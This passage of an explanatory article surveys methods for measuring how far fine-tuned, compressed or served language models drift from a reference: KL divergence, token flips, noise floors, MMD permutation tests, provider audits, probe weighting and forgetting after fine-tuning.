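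The figures for compression look too large to take literally. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the passages contain about 0.71 bits per byte, so a divergence of 0.44 would mean text from the original model takes roughly 60 per cent more space under a code designed for its 8-bit version. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, computed KL from next-token probabilities instead and found a median of 0.108 nats per token for models rounded to 4 bits. If a token averages about four bytes, the 4-bit figure in the table is roughly 1.4 nats per token, more than ten times as much. The two studies used different models, texts and compression methods, which may explain part of the gap. But the variance formula squares differences over whole passages, so a few passages with extreme scores can inflate the estimate. The order of the rows in the table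 is probably more reliable than the values.

Kishino and colleagues also checked whether their choice of passages mattered. They drew a new set of 10,000 from the same part of the Pile and recomputed the distances between all the checkpoints of Pythia-410M after the initial warm-up. The old and new distances had a correlation of 0.99, which is good evidence that 10,000 passages are enough to represent the Pile for that model. This check provides no evidence about conversations or borderline requests, and the researchers expect that restricting the passages to one domain would change the shape of a model's path through training.

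### Scoring responses to prompts

The Pile passages have no prompts, but most people use a chatbot by asking it something. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) therefore scored fixed pairs of prompts and responses. The score is the logarithm of the probability a model gives the response after reading the prompt. The centring and variance steps are the same as before. The result estimates the KL divergence between the models' response distributions, averaged over the prompts.

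They mapped 552 models with pairs from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. To test the estimate, they had eight chat models write responses to 10,000 prompts and computed the KL divergence from those responses. Its rank correlation with the estimate was 0.94. In another test, with 24 models and 1,000 prompts, the correlation was 0.83. These tests are closer to ordinary use than those with the Pile, because they used responses that the models wrote.

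A model's position also depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt moved the models in a consistent direction, and repeating the prompt moved them in another. Doing both moved a model by approximately the sum of the two shifts, with a median error of about 6 per cent. An apparent difference between two checkpoints could therefore come from different prompt templates.

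The responses still have to resemble what the models would generate. If a fine-tuned checkpoint refuses a request that the base model answers, and the fixed response is an answer, the score shows how improbable that answer has become but not what the checkpoint would generate instead. The choice of responses can also determine whether the score rises or falls. After one version of SmolLM2, a small model, was fine-tuned on Tulu 3 data, its average score rose from −246 to −138 on the Tulu 3 responses but fell from −86 to −121 on responses from another collection, Infinity-Instruct. The method also requires access to the probabilities, and Oyama and colleagues tested it only on models with public weights.

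### How many decisions a divergence changes

People who rely on a model often want to know how many of its outputs have changed, which a KL value doesn't measure directly. Felicio studied how the two are related in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text. There were nine kinds of disturbance, including rounding the weights, setting some to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. At every position in a text, Felicio recorded the KL divergence, the total variation and whether the most likely token had changed. Felicio calls such a change a flip, although there is no right or wrong answer.

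The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average total variation is 0.04, about 4 per cent of the top tokens will have changed. This pattern holds over many positions but not at each one. In the two-token cases, the top token stayed the same at a total variation of 0.3 and changed at 0.02.

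Felicio proves that the top token at a single position can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the first two-token case, the gap is 0.8, so a change would need a total variation of at least 0.4. In the second, the gap is 0.02, so 0.01 is enough. But this rule would allow far more changes than occurred. The ratio is close to 1 because compression disturbs the probabilities much as random noise would. When Felicio simulated such noise, the predicted ratios had a median error of about 3 per cent.

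KL is less directly related to changed decisions. When a disturbance is small, doubling it doubles the movement of the top two probabilities but quadruples the KL divergence, so the number of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of KL. In the models Felicio tested, for instance, training a model in advance to tolerate compression cut KL to 29–57 per cent of its usual value, but cut the number of changed tokens only to 55–77 per cent.

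The multiplier in front of the square root varied from 0.13 to 0.565 across the combinations of model and text, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of the top tokens had changed. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over the tokens before taking the root. For example, two texts could both have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the root is 0.1 at each position. In the second, one token in ten has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, so the roots average 0.032. If changes are proportional to the root at each position, the second text has about a third as many as the first.

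Worked solutions to arithmetic problems resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread more evenly. Total variation avoids the problem because computing it doesn't require taking a root.

This matters when people compare reports. Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 per cent and checked how often the one with more changes had the smaller distance:

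| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on a new collection of Python programs. The ratio for total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight, while three predictions about KL each failed in at least half of them. In a further test on three new models, one had a ratio of about 0.91 on code, so the ratio is not the same for every model.

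None of this has been shown for fine-tuning, and Felicio warns against assuming it. Unlike random noise, fine-tuning can push many tokens in the same direction. If it made a model more confident everywhere, moving each pair of probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation would be 0.3 and no top token would change. Counting the changed top tokens directly is better when both checkpoints can be run on the probes. The count is still a poor guide to how much complete answers differ, because in normal use one changed token early on can alter everything after it.

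### Better or worse

Developers often use KL divergence to choose among compressed versions of a model, assuming that a smaller divergence means a better version. Nikolić and colleagues tested this with 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, which specialises in code. They compared each version's KL divergence from the original with its average score on a set of benchmarks.

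Across all the versions, a larger divergence went with a lower score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, which a developer would normally choose from, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. Most of the overall correlation came from heavily compressed versions that were visibly damaged.

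The researchers set the boundary of the "closest" group at a point where the correlation was not significant, so that result is partly circular. They therefore repeated the analysis with versions that kept at least 99 per cent of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This test is fairer, but picking versions with similar scores also tends to weaken any correlation. The groups had only 16 to 22 members, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

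A simple identity explains how a divergence can be uninformative about quality. On a benchmark of $N$ questions, let $V$ be the number of flips and $f$ the share of them that go from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

In an invented example, 20 flips on 200 questions raise the score by 4 percentage points if 14 are improvements and lower it by 4 points if only 6 are. In the group closest to the original, KL's rank correlation with the number of flips was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the share of improvements were −0.14 and −0.41, neither significant. KL therefore tracked the amount of change fairly well but was a poor guide to whether the changes were good. Felicio found that two versions of Gemma-3-4B, each with some of its weights set to zero, had the same KL divergence on arithmetic problems and nearly the same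 share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Measuring KL on each question separately did not help predict which version would answer it correctly. Nikolić and colleagues paired one compressed version of Qwen with each of five others and looked at programming problems that only one of the two solved. The version with the smaller divergence on a problem solved it between 42 and 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

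## Telling a real difference from noise

A model that samples its answers can give different ones when run twice on the same probes, so a distance above zero does not show that two versions behave differently. The noise floor is the distance between two such runs of the same model, and the distance between two versions is hard to interpret without knowing the size of this floor.

### Why a model differs from itself

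Most of the variation comes from random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the software draws each token from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

A model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, which should make it repeat itself exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025) that the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. They cite an experiment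 in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one input 1,000 times through a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs.

The system around the model can also change. Anthropic disclosed a bug that went unnoticed for weeks and kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Gao and colleagues found a smaller change in Llama 3.1, whose standard prompt template inserts the current date, so the same request gives the model slightly different input on different days. Two runs on one afternoon will miss such changes, so a noise floor measured from them is too low for comparing versions tested months apart.

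### How much answers vary

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's interface, and to a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs.

| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.240 | 0.572 |
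| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.093 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Nicholson treats this fraction as roughly the chance that a second call gives a new answer, but it is a poor estimate of how often two runs disagree. Seven distinct answers in 30 runs give a fraction of 0.23. If one answer came up 24 times and the other six once each, two runs would disagree 37 per cent of the time. If the seven were about equally common, they would disagree 89 per cent of the time. The fraction also counts any change of wording as a new answer.

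The study covers only two models, and the gap between them may reflect OpenAI's servers as much as the models. Nicholson also reports fixing the random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. That would normally make a local model give the same answer every time, even at temperature 0.7, so it is unclear how the seeds were used. It is still believable that, broadly, temperature 0 leaves some variation and almost no long answer recurs word for word at 0.7.

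Comparing extracted answers instead of whole texts lowers the noise considerably. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early study of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 0.1. One task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 such questions fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent, and 67.6 per cent of its final answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6 to 48.2 per cent, and 77.2 per cent of its answers changed.

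Kaplan reports that the same study also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked the same question again. Kaplan gives rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent but doesn't say which model each belongs to. Counting happy numbers takes many steps and may be noisier than that, but noise is very unlikely to explain a 48-point fall in accuracy. A better explanation is that the June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its working. Its average response shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10.

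### Subtracting self-disagreement

Let $p_a$ be the chance that model A gives answer $a$ to a probe, and $q_a$ the chance that model B does. A draw from A and a draw from B agree with probability $\sum_a p_a q_a$, so the expected disagreement between the models is $1-\sum_a p_a q_a$. By the same reasoning, two draws from A disagree with probability $1-\sum_a p_a^2$, and two from B with probability $1-\sum_a q_a^2$. Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreements gives

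$$\left(1-\sum_a p_a q_a\right)-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\sum_a p_a^2\right)+\left(1-\sum_a q_a^2\right)\right]=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

The ones cancel, leaving the expansion of half of $(p_a-q_a)^2$. The result is zero only when the two models have identical probabilities, and it reaches 1 when each model has one answer it always gives and those answers differ.

In the earlier two-token example, A gives the tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the self-disagreement of 0.48 from the disagreement of 0.52 leaves 0.04. The formula also gives ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04.

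Measuring the noise floor of the base model alone can hide a real change. Suppose, using invented figures, that the base model refuses a borderline request half the time and the fine-tuned checkpoint always refuses it. Their responses disagree 50 per cent of the time, but so do two responses from the base model, so subtracting the base model's noise leaves nothing. Two responses from the checkpoint never disagree. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors, 25 per cent, leaves 25 per cent, or 0.25, which matches the formula.

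The correction squares the differences, so small shifts give values close to zero. A shift of 0.1 in each of two probabilities gives 0.01, and a shift of 0.4 in each gives 0.16. An estimate from a limited number of answers can also come out slightly negative by chance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Exact agreement is too strict for long answers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes the same subtraction with a formula that gives credit for partial resemblance. Such a formula, which scores how alike two answers are, is a kernel. With $\bar{k}$ for the average score over pairs of independent answers,

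$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\bar{k}(A,A)+\bar{k}(B,B)-2\,\bar{k}(A,B)$$

If the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the averages are rates of agreement, and the example gives 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. In general, $\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_a(p_a-q_a)^2$, which is twice the corrected disagreement. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare which tools two models choose. Gao and colleagues call the squared quantity MMD, so anyone comparing their figures with others has to check whether the others are squared too.

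For long answers, Gao and colleagues use the count of matching positions described earlier, a kernel related to the Hamming distance. It needs fewer samples than exact matching, but the resulting MMD depends only on how common each token is at each position. Suppose one model writes "yes yes" and "no no" equally often, and another writes "yes no" and "no yes" equally often. Their MMD under this kernel is zero, although they never give the same answer.

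### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test is a way to find out whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce. It has four steps.

1. Collect answers from both versions on the same probes. For their main simulations, Gao and colleagues took an average of ten 50-token continuations for each of 25 Wikipedia prompts from each model.
2. Compute the squared MMD between the two sets of answers.
3. Put all the answers together, shuffle the labels that record which version wrote which answer, and compute the squared MMD again. Repeat this many times.
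4. Find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value. If it falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 5 per cent, conclude that the versions differ.

If the versions behave identically, the labels are arbitrary and the real split should look like any other way of dividing the answers. Suppose one version answers "yes" four times and the other "no" four times. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, and only two completely separate the yeses from the noes, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three answers from each version, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.1, so even total disagreement could not reach the 5 per cent level on a single probe.

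A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. The test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. They got that figure by drawing 1,000 new pairs of samples from the original model, which takes many more samples than the alternative of shuffling labels. Shuffling can reduce power somewhat, but they found the same trends with it.

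Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit compression every time in Llama-3 70B, 79 per cent of the time in Llama-3 8B and only 8 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. It also raised a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time when comparing Llama-3.1 8B with itself, so a negative result for that model would be almost no evidence against 8-bit compression.

For their audit of 31 commercial services, Gao and colleagues made the test stricter. They compared each service with the original weights at two numerical precisions, and counted a difference only if the test rejected both at the 1 per cent level. They repeated this on ten samples and flagged a service if it failed on at least half. Perplexity's services failed on every model and every set of prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on code and on general instructions,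 so a pass applies only to the kind of probe used.

A service can fail a test even if the provider has not changed the model's weights. Wang and colleagues added hidden instructions to models, like those providers often put before a user's request, without changing the weights. The MMD test on text rejected 67 per cent of these comparisons. Their own test, which gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks, rejected 7 per cent. They count all these rejections as false positives, which is right if the aim is to identify the weights, but many may be correct for someone who wants to know whether the service behaves differently.

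### Ranks and matched seeds

An auditor who can run the reference model locally can also use its probabilities. *DiFR* describes a test by Zhu and colleagues in which the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering of scores. If the service's answers fall near either end too often, that is evidence of a difference.

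When Wang and colleagues compared 36 models with themselves, the rank-based test wrongly found a difference in two cases, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level, and the MMD test found none. With hidden instructions added, the rank-based test found a difference in 53 per cent of comparisons, somewhat fewer than the MMD test.

Both methods test whether two collections of answers could have come from the same probabilities. *DiFR* instead removes most of the sampling noise by matching the random seed. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. A trusted copy of the model with the same seed adds the same random numbers, so it should choose the same token unless rounding differences change the result. At each position, the copy chooses a token based on the provider's text up to that point, so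 one mismatch does not affect later comparisons.

When the choices differ, the method measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the copy's highest total. Suppose the highest total is 5.2. Rounding could explain a provider's token with a total of 5.1, but probably not one with a total of 2.0. Averaging these shortfalls over many tokens gives a score to compare with scores from runs known to be correct.

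In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the provider ran the model properly. They could detect 4-bit compression of the model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of only the model's stored record of earlier text. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It also requires either control of the seed or answers at temperature 0. A dishonest provider could pass checks at temperature 0 by running the proper model only for those requests.

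Matching seeds doesn't settle how much numerical variation counts as noise. For one Qwen model, a widely used software library produced deviations as large as those from the 8-bit compression, even without any compression. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main baseline. Including it would have made the compression much harder to tell from normal operation.

*DiFR* includes a second method, which compares the models' internal activations in compressed form. It detected 4-bit compression of a model from two tokens, because activations can differ even when the chosen token is the same. The method is therefore a sensitive check on the computation, but it does not measure distance in behaviour.

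### Stating the resolution of a measurement

A report that finds no difference should state how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan's study of models fine-tuned on medical advice shows how to do this. Its main measure is the share of answers an automatic classifier labels acceptable, and drift is the change in that share between two versions. Unlike a disagreement rate, this change can be positive or negative, so it should average zero without correction when a model is compared with itself.

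Kaplan had every version answer every probe twice. On questions about whether a model would take more resources than it needs, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

The smallest drift that such a study can detect 80 per cent of the time, with a test at the 5 per cent level, is about 2.8 standard errors. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.) For those questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

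Extra wordings of the same question help less than new questions. Kaplan used six wordings of each of 30 questions, but answers to the same question tend to be correlated, which made the variance up to three times what it would have been with independent answers. He therefore computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. A better classifier would also have helped little, because the one he used contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

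When Kaplan found no drift, he reported the smallest range around zero that contained the 90 per cent interval. For the 1.2-point gap mentioned earlier, at three-quarters harmful advice with reasoning on, the range was ±2.9. With reasoning off, the version trained on one-quarter harmful advice was 4.7 points below the one trained on correct advice, and the range was ±9.2. Neither drift was statistically significant, but the second could still be large. Even the first range is somewhat too narrow because it omits differences between server sessions, which shifted the unmodified model's results by up to 3 points.

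These figures measure behaviour, as do Kaplan's counts of harmful medical answers and unanswered questions, and the scores a second model gave the replies. He also took internal readings of how far a model's activations move in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the power-seeking reading moved 71 per cent as far as it did when all of it was harmful, while the answers given with reasoning on barely changed. But training on correct advice alone also moved the reading, without making the answers worse, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from adding harmful content. A large internal shift is therefore weak evidence about how differently a model will answer.

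### Detecting a difference and measuring its size

A p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference. Suppose one checkpoint refuses 50 per cent of requests and another refuses 51 per cent, with 100,000 answers from each. The difference is statistically significant, though few users would notice it. If two other checkpoints refuse 40 and 60 per cent, with 20 answers from each, the difference is not significant, but the true difference could still be large. Ranking pairs by p-value would put the first pair further apart.

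Measuring the size of a difference means estimating the distance and giving an interval for it, which usually takes more data than testing whether a difference exists. Gao and colleagues used ten answers per prompt to test the commercial services but 100 to estimate how far each was from the original. On Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had a squared MMD of 0.03 from Meta's weights. It helps to compare that number with the distance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also 0.03 from the same Llama model. The interval around an estimate covers chance variation in the answers, but not how the distance would change with another kind of probe.

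Wang and colleagues' test of tool choices found a difference in all 630 pairs of different models, so the pairs can be ranked by distance but not by test result. In seven of eight model families, members were on average about two to three times closer to one another than to models from other families. The exception was Hermes, whose developers had applied one fine-tuning recipe to three different base models. Each Hermes model was closer to its own base than to the other two.

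## Why the distance depends on the probes

In the earlier toy table, changing only the probe weights reversed which checkpoint was further from the base model. This can happen because fine-tuning rarely changes a model's behaviour by the same amount on every kind of prompt. One checkpoint may write programs quite differently from the base model but handle borderline requests the same way, while another may write similar programs but handle those requests differently.

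### Two checkpoints that change places

Suppose that checkpoint B disagrees with the base model on 40 per cent of code probes and 5 per cent of borderline requests, while checkpoint C disagrees on 10 per cent of code probes and 30 per cent of borderline requests. (The figures are invented, and this B is not the one in the toy table.) If code has weight $w$ and borderline requests have the remaining $1-w$, the distances from the base model are

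$$d_B = 0.40w + 0.05(1-w) = 0.05 + 0.35w$$

$$d_C = 0.10w + 0.30(1-w) = 0.30 - 0.20w$$

The two distances are equal when $0.55w = 0.25$, which gives $w = 5/11$, or about 0.45. Below that weight, C is further from the base model, and above it, B is.

| Weight on code | Distance of B | Distance of C | Further from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.20 | B |
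| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.14 | B |

B's distance almost triples from the first row to the last, and C's falls by nearly half. Each row is correct for someone whose requests have that row's mix.

However the domains are weighted, B's distance stays between 0.05 and 0.40 and C's between 0.10 and 0.30, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest components. Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero, so choosing probes also means choosing weights. Someone who tested only code would get 0.40 for B and 0.10 for C, and would not learn that C now treats borderline requests differently.

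The same thing happens with real models. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages and another on the model's own rephrasings of them. The table shows accuracy in per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

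| Version of Qwen3-8B | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.5 | 34.7 |
| Trained on the passages | 75.5 | 26.9 |
| Trained on rephrasings | 49.9 | 34.5 |

The accuracy of the version trained on rephrasings changed by 35.6 points on IFEval and 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the other version's changed by 10.0 and 7.8. If distance is the weighted average of these changes, the version trained on rephrasings moved farther when IFEval has more than about 23 per cent of the weight, and the other moved farther when it has less. If distance is instead the disagreement rate, in which opposite flips do not cancel out, the order might switch at a different weight or not at all.

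The largest changes can be on tasks far from the topic of the training material. After standard training on the same news passages, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost 25.4 points on mathematics but gained 0.9 on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. The researchers think fine-tuning tends to undo what the later stages of the original training had added. They compared seven benchmarks in each of four models, and the scores that those stages had raised most generally fell most, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.98. Seven benchmarks per model is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in all four models.

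### When the order cannot change

Let $\delta_i^B$ and $\delta_i^C$ be the differences between each checkpoint and the base model on probe $i$. The gap between the two distances is

$$d_B - d_C = \sum_i w_i\left(\delta_i^B - \delta_i^C\right)$$

If B's difference is at least as large as C's on every probe, no term in the sum is negative, so B's distance cannot be smaller whatever the weights. If B's difference is larger on one probe and C's is larger on another, putting nearly all the weight on the first probe makes B further away, and putting it on the second makes C further away. The order of the two distances is therefore the same under every weighting only if one checkpoint's difference is at least as large as the other's on every probe.

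Real checkpoints will seldom meet this condition. Suppose that B has changed its answer on 400 of 1,000 probes and C on three. If B still agrees with the base model on even one of those three, some weighting puts C further from the base model than B. But that weighting would have to give almost all the weight to one probe, and nobody would have a reason to choose it, so failing the condition is only a weak objection to a ranking.

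Two milder conditions are more useful. If the weights of probes within each domain are fixed and only the weights of the domains vary, B's average difference has to be at least as large in every domain. If people agree on a range of domain weights, the order has to hold only within that range. With two domains the gap is linear in $w$, here $0.55w - 0.25$, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. Anyone who thinks code should get at least half the weight should conclude that B has moved further.

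### Sampling variation and a change of population

Two probe sets can also give different distances by chance. In a population that is half code and half borderline requests, B's true distance is 0.225 and C's is 0.20. If the two checkpoints' changes are independent within each domain, C will measure as further away than B in about three out of ten random sets of 100 probes, but in almost no random sets of 10,000.

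But 10,000 probes from a population with 20 per cent code would give distances of about 0.12 and 0.26. Those figures would be precise but wrong for someone interested in an even mix.

The total error is the sum of the two effects:

$$\hat{d} - d_{\text{target}} = \left(\hat{d} - d_{\text{source}}\right) + \left(d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{target}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the measured distance, $d_{\text{source}}$ is the true distance in the population that supplied the probes, and $d_{\text{target}}$ is the true distance in the population that matters to the user. Suppose someone draws 100 probes from the even mix and measures 0.25 for B, but B's users will send only 20 per cent code. The true distance for those users is 0.12, so the error is 0.13, of which 0.025 comes from chance and 0.105 from the change of population. Using four times as many probes would typically halve the error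 from chance but leave the error from the change of population the same.

Confidence intervals from resampling the probes cover only the error due to which probes happened to be sampled. The near-perfect agreement that Kishino and colleagues found between two random selections of passages from the Pile is also evidence only about this sampling error. A second error arises when the probes differ from what users will ask for. Reweighting the domains can remove some of it, but only if the probe set includes every domain that matters and its code probes resemble the code users will ask for.

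### Predicting forgetting from the new task

A distance measured on one population of probes would still be useful if it reliably predicted changes on others. Research on forgetting tests whether it does. Models often get worse at old tasks after fine-tuning on a new one, and developers can't test every old task. They do have inputs from the new task, so they would like to use those to estimate how much worse the model has become at the old ones.

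Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reported that they could. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers it is given, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with various settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

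At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL versions had forgotten much less. They were also closer to the base model in KL divergence, which the researchers computed on inputs from the new task, with the base model as the first argument. A quadratic curve based on KL alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

To test the idea more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even and to recognise items of clothing, using 500 pictures of each kind. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL on the digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80 per cent for total variation distance and 34 to 58 per cent for measures of change in the weights.

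They also worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the smallest possible KL from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers reduced the KL deliberately and forgetting fell with it. But they did this only in the small network, and they say they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage old skills.

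### A weaker correlation from another study

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only moderate (0.52). Its square, 27 per cent, can be roughly compared with the 71 per cent from *RL's Razor*.

Their figure comes from 18 fine-tuned versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained each model separately on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, using three methods for each task: RL, supervised training on a larger model's answers, and supervised training on the model's own correct answers. They measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy across the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks.

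Both studies put the base model first in the KL and used inputs from the new task, so neither the direction of KL nor the general type of input can explain the weaker result. However, *Retaining by Doing* estimated KL from only 100 examples, and its correlation combines distances from three different sets of inputs. The table below shows the correlation for each task, calculated from the study's published figures. The last row shows the correlation the researchers reported.

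| New task | KL after supervised training | KL after RL | Correlation of KL with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25–61 | 1.5–2.6 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 3–48 | 0.4–4.1 | 0.90 |
| Countdown | 797–1,255 | 35–71 | 0.90 |
| All three together | 3–1,255 | 0.4–71 | 0.52 |

KL was far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, but forgetting was not. After RL on Countdown, the Llama model had a KL of 70.6 and had become 0.6 points better at the other tasks. After supervised training on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, the Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 and had become 14 points worse. KL might be larger on Countdown because the responses are longer, if the figures are totals over whole responses. A KL of 50 doesn't mean the same thing on every task, and treating it as if it did weakens the correlation between KL and forgetting.

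The higher correlations within each task don't strongly support *RL's Razor* either. Each is calculated from only six versions, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Most of the correlation also comes from the difference between RL, which had low KL and little forgetting, and supervised training, which had more of both. Between the two kinds of supervised training, the version with the larger KL forgot less in four of six comparisons. Some of those gaps were small enough to be noise, but KL was at best a rough guide to which supervised version had forgotten more. *RL's Razor* tested a much wider range of training settings, which may also help explain its stronger result.

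*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* reports a further test with larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on either the news-style passages or 3,226 biomedical documents, with six training variants for each pairing of model and dataset. They computed KL on the training documents and correlated it with forgetting on two benchmarks.

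| Model | Training documents | Correlation with forgetting on IFEval | Correlation with forgetting on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

For both models, a larger KL went with more forgetting of instruction following when the documents were news, and with less forgetting when they were biomedical. None of the eight correlations is statistically significant, so the change of sign may be due to chance. Still, the results cast doubt on whether KL on the new material generally predicts forgetting as well as it did in the small image network.

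### Measuring KL on the old tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL divergence should be measured on inputs from the old task, because forgetting happens there. They prove that a small enough KL divergence on those inputs guarantees little forgetting.

1. The change in accuracy cannot exceed the total variation between the old and new models' responses.
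2. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality.
3. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs of its tokens, averaged over responses that the old model writes.

For responses of up to $H$ tokens with an average KL of $K$ nats per token, this gives

$$\left|\text{change in accuracy}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{HK}{2}}$$

With 100 tokens and a KL of 0.0002, accuracy can change by at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. With 1,000 tokens and a KL of 0.01, the limit is 2.2, which is uninformative because accuracy can't change by more than 1. The guarantee is of little use for long responses unless the KL is tiny. It is also only an upper limit, so a model with a large KL on the old task may have lost no accuracy.

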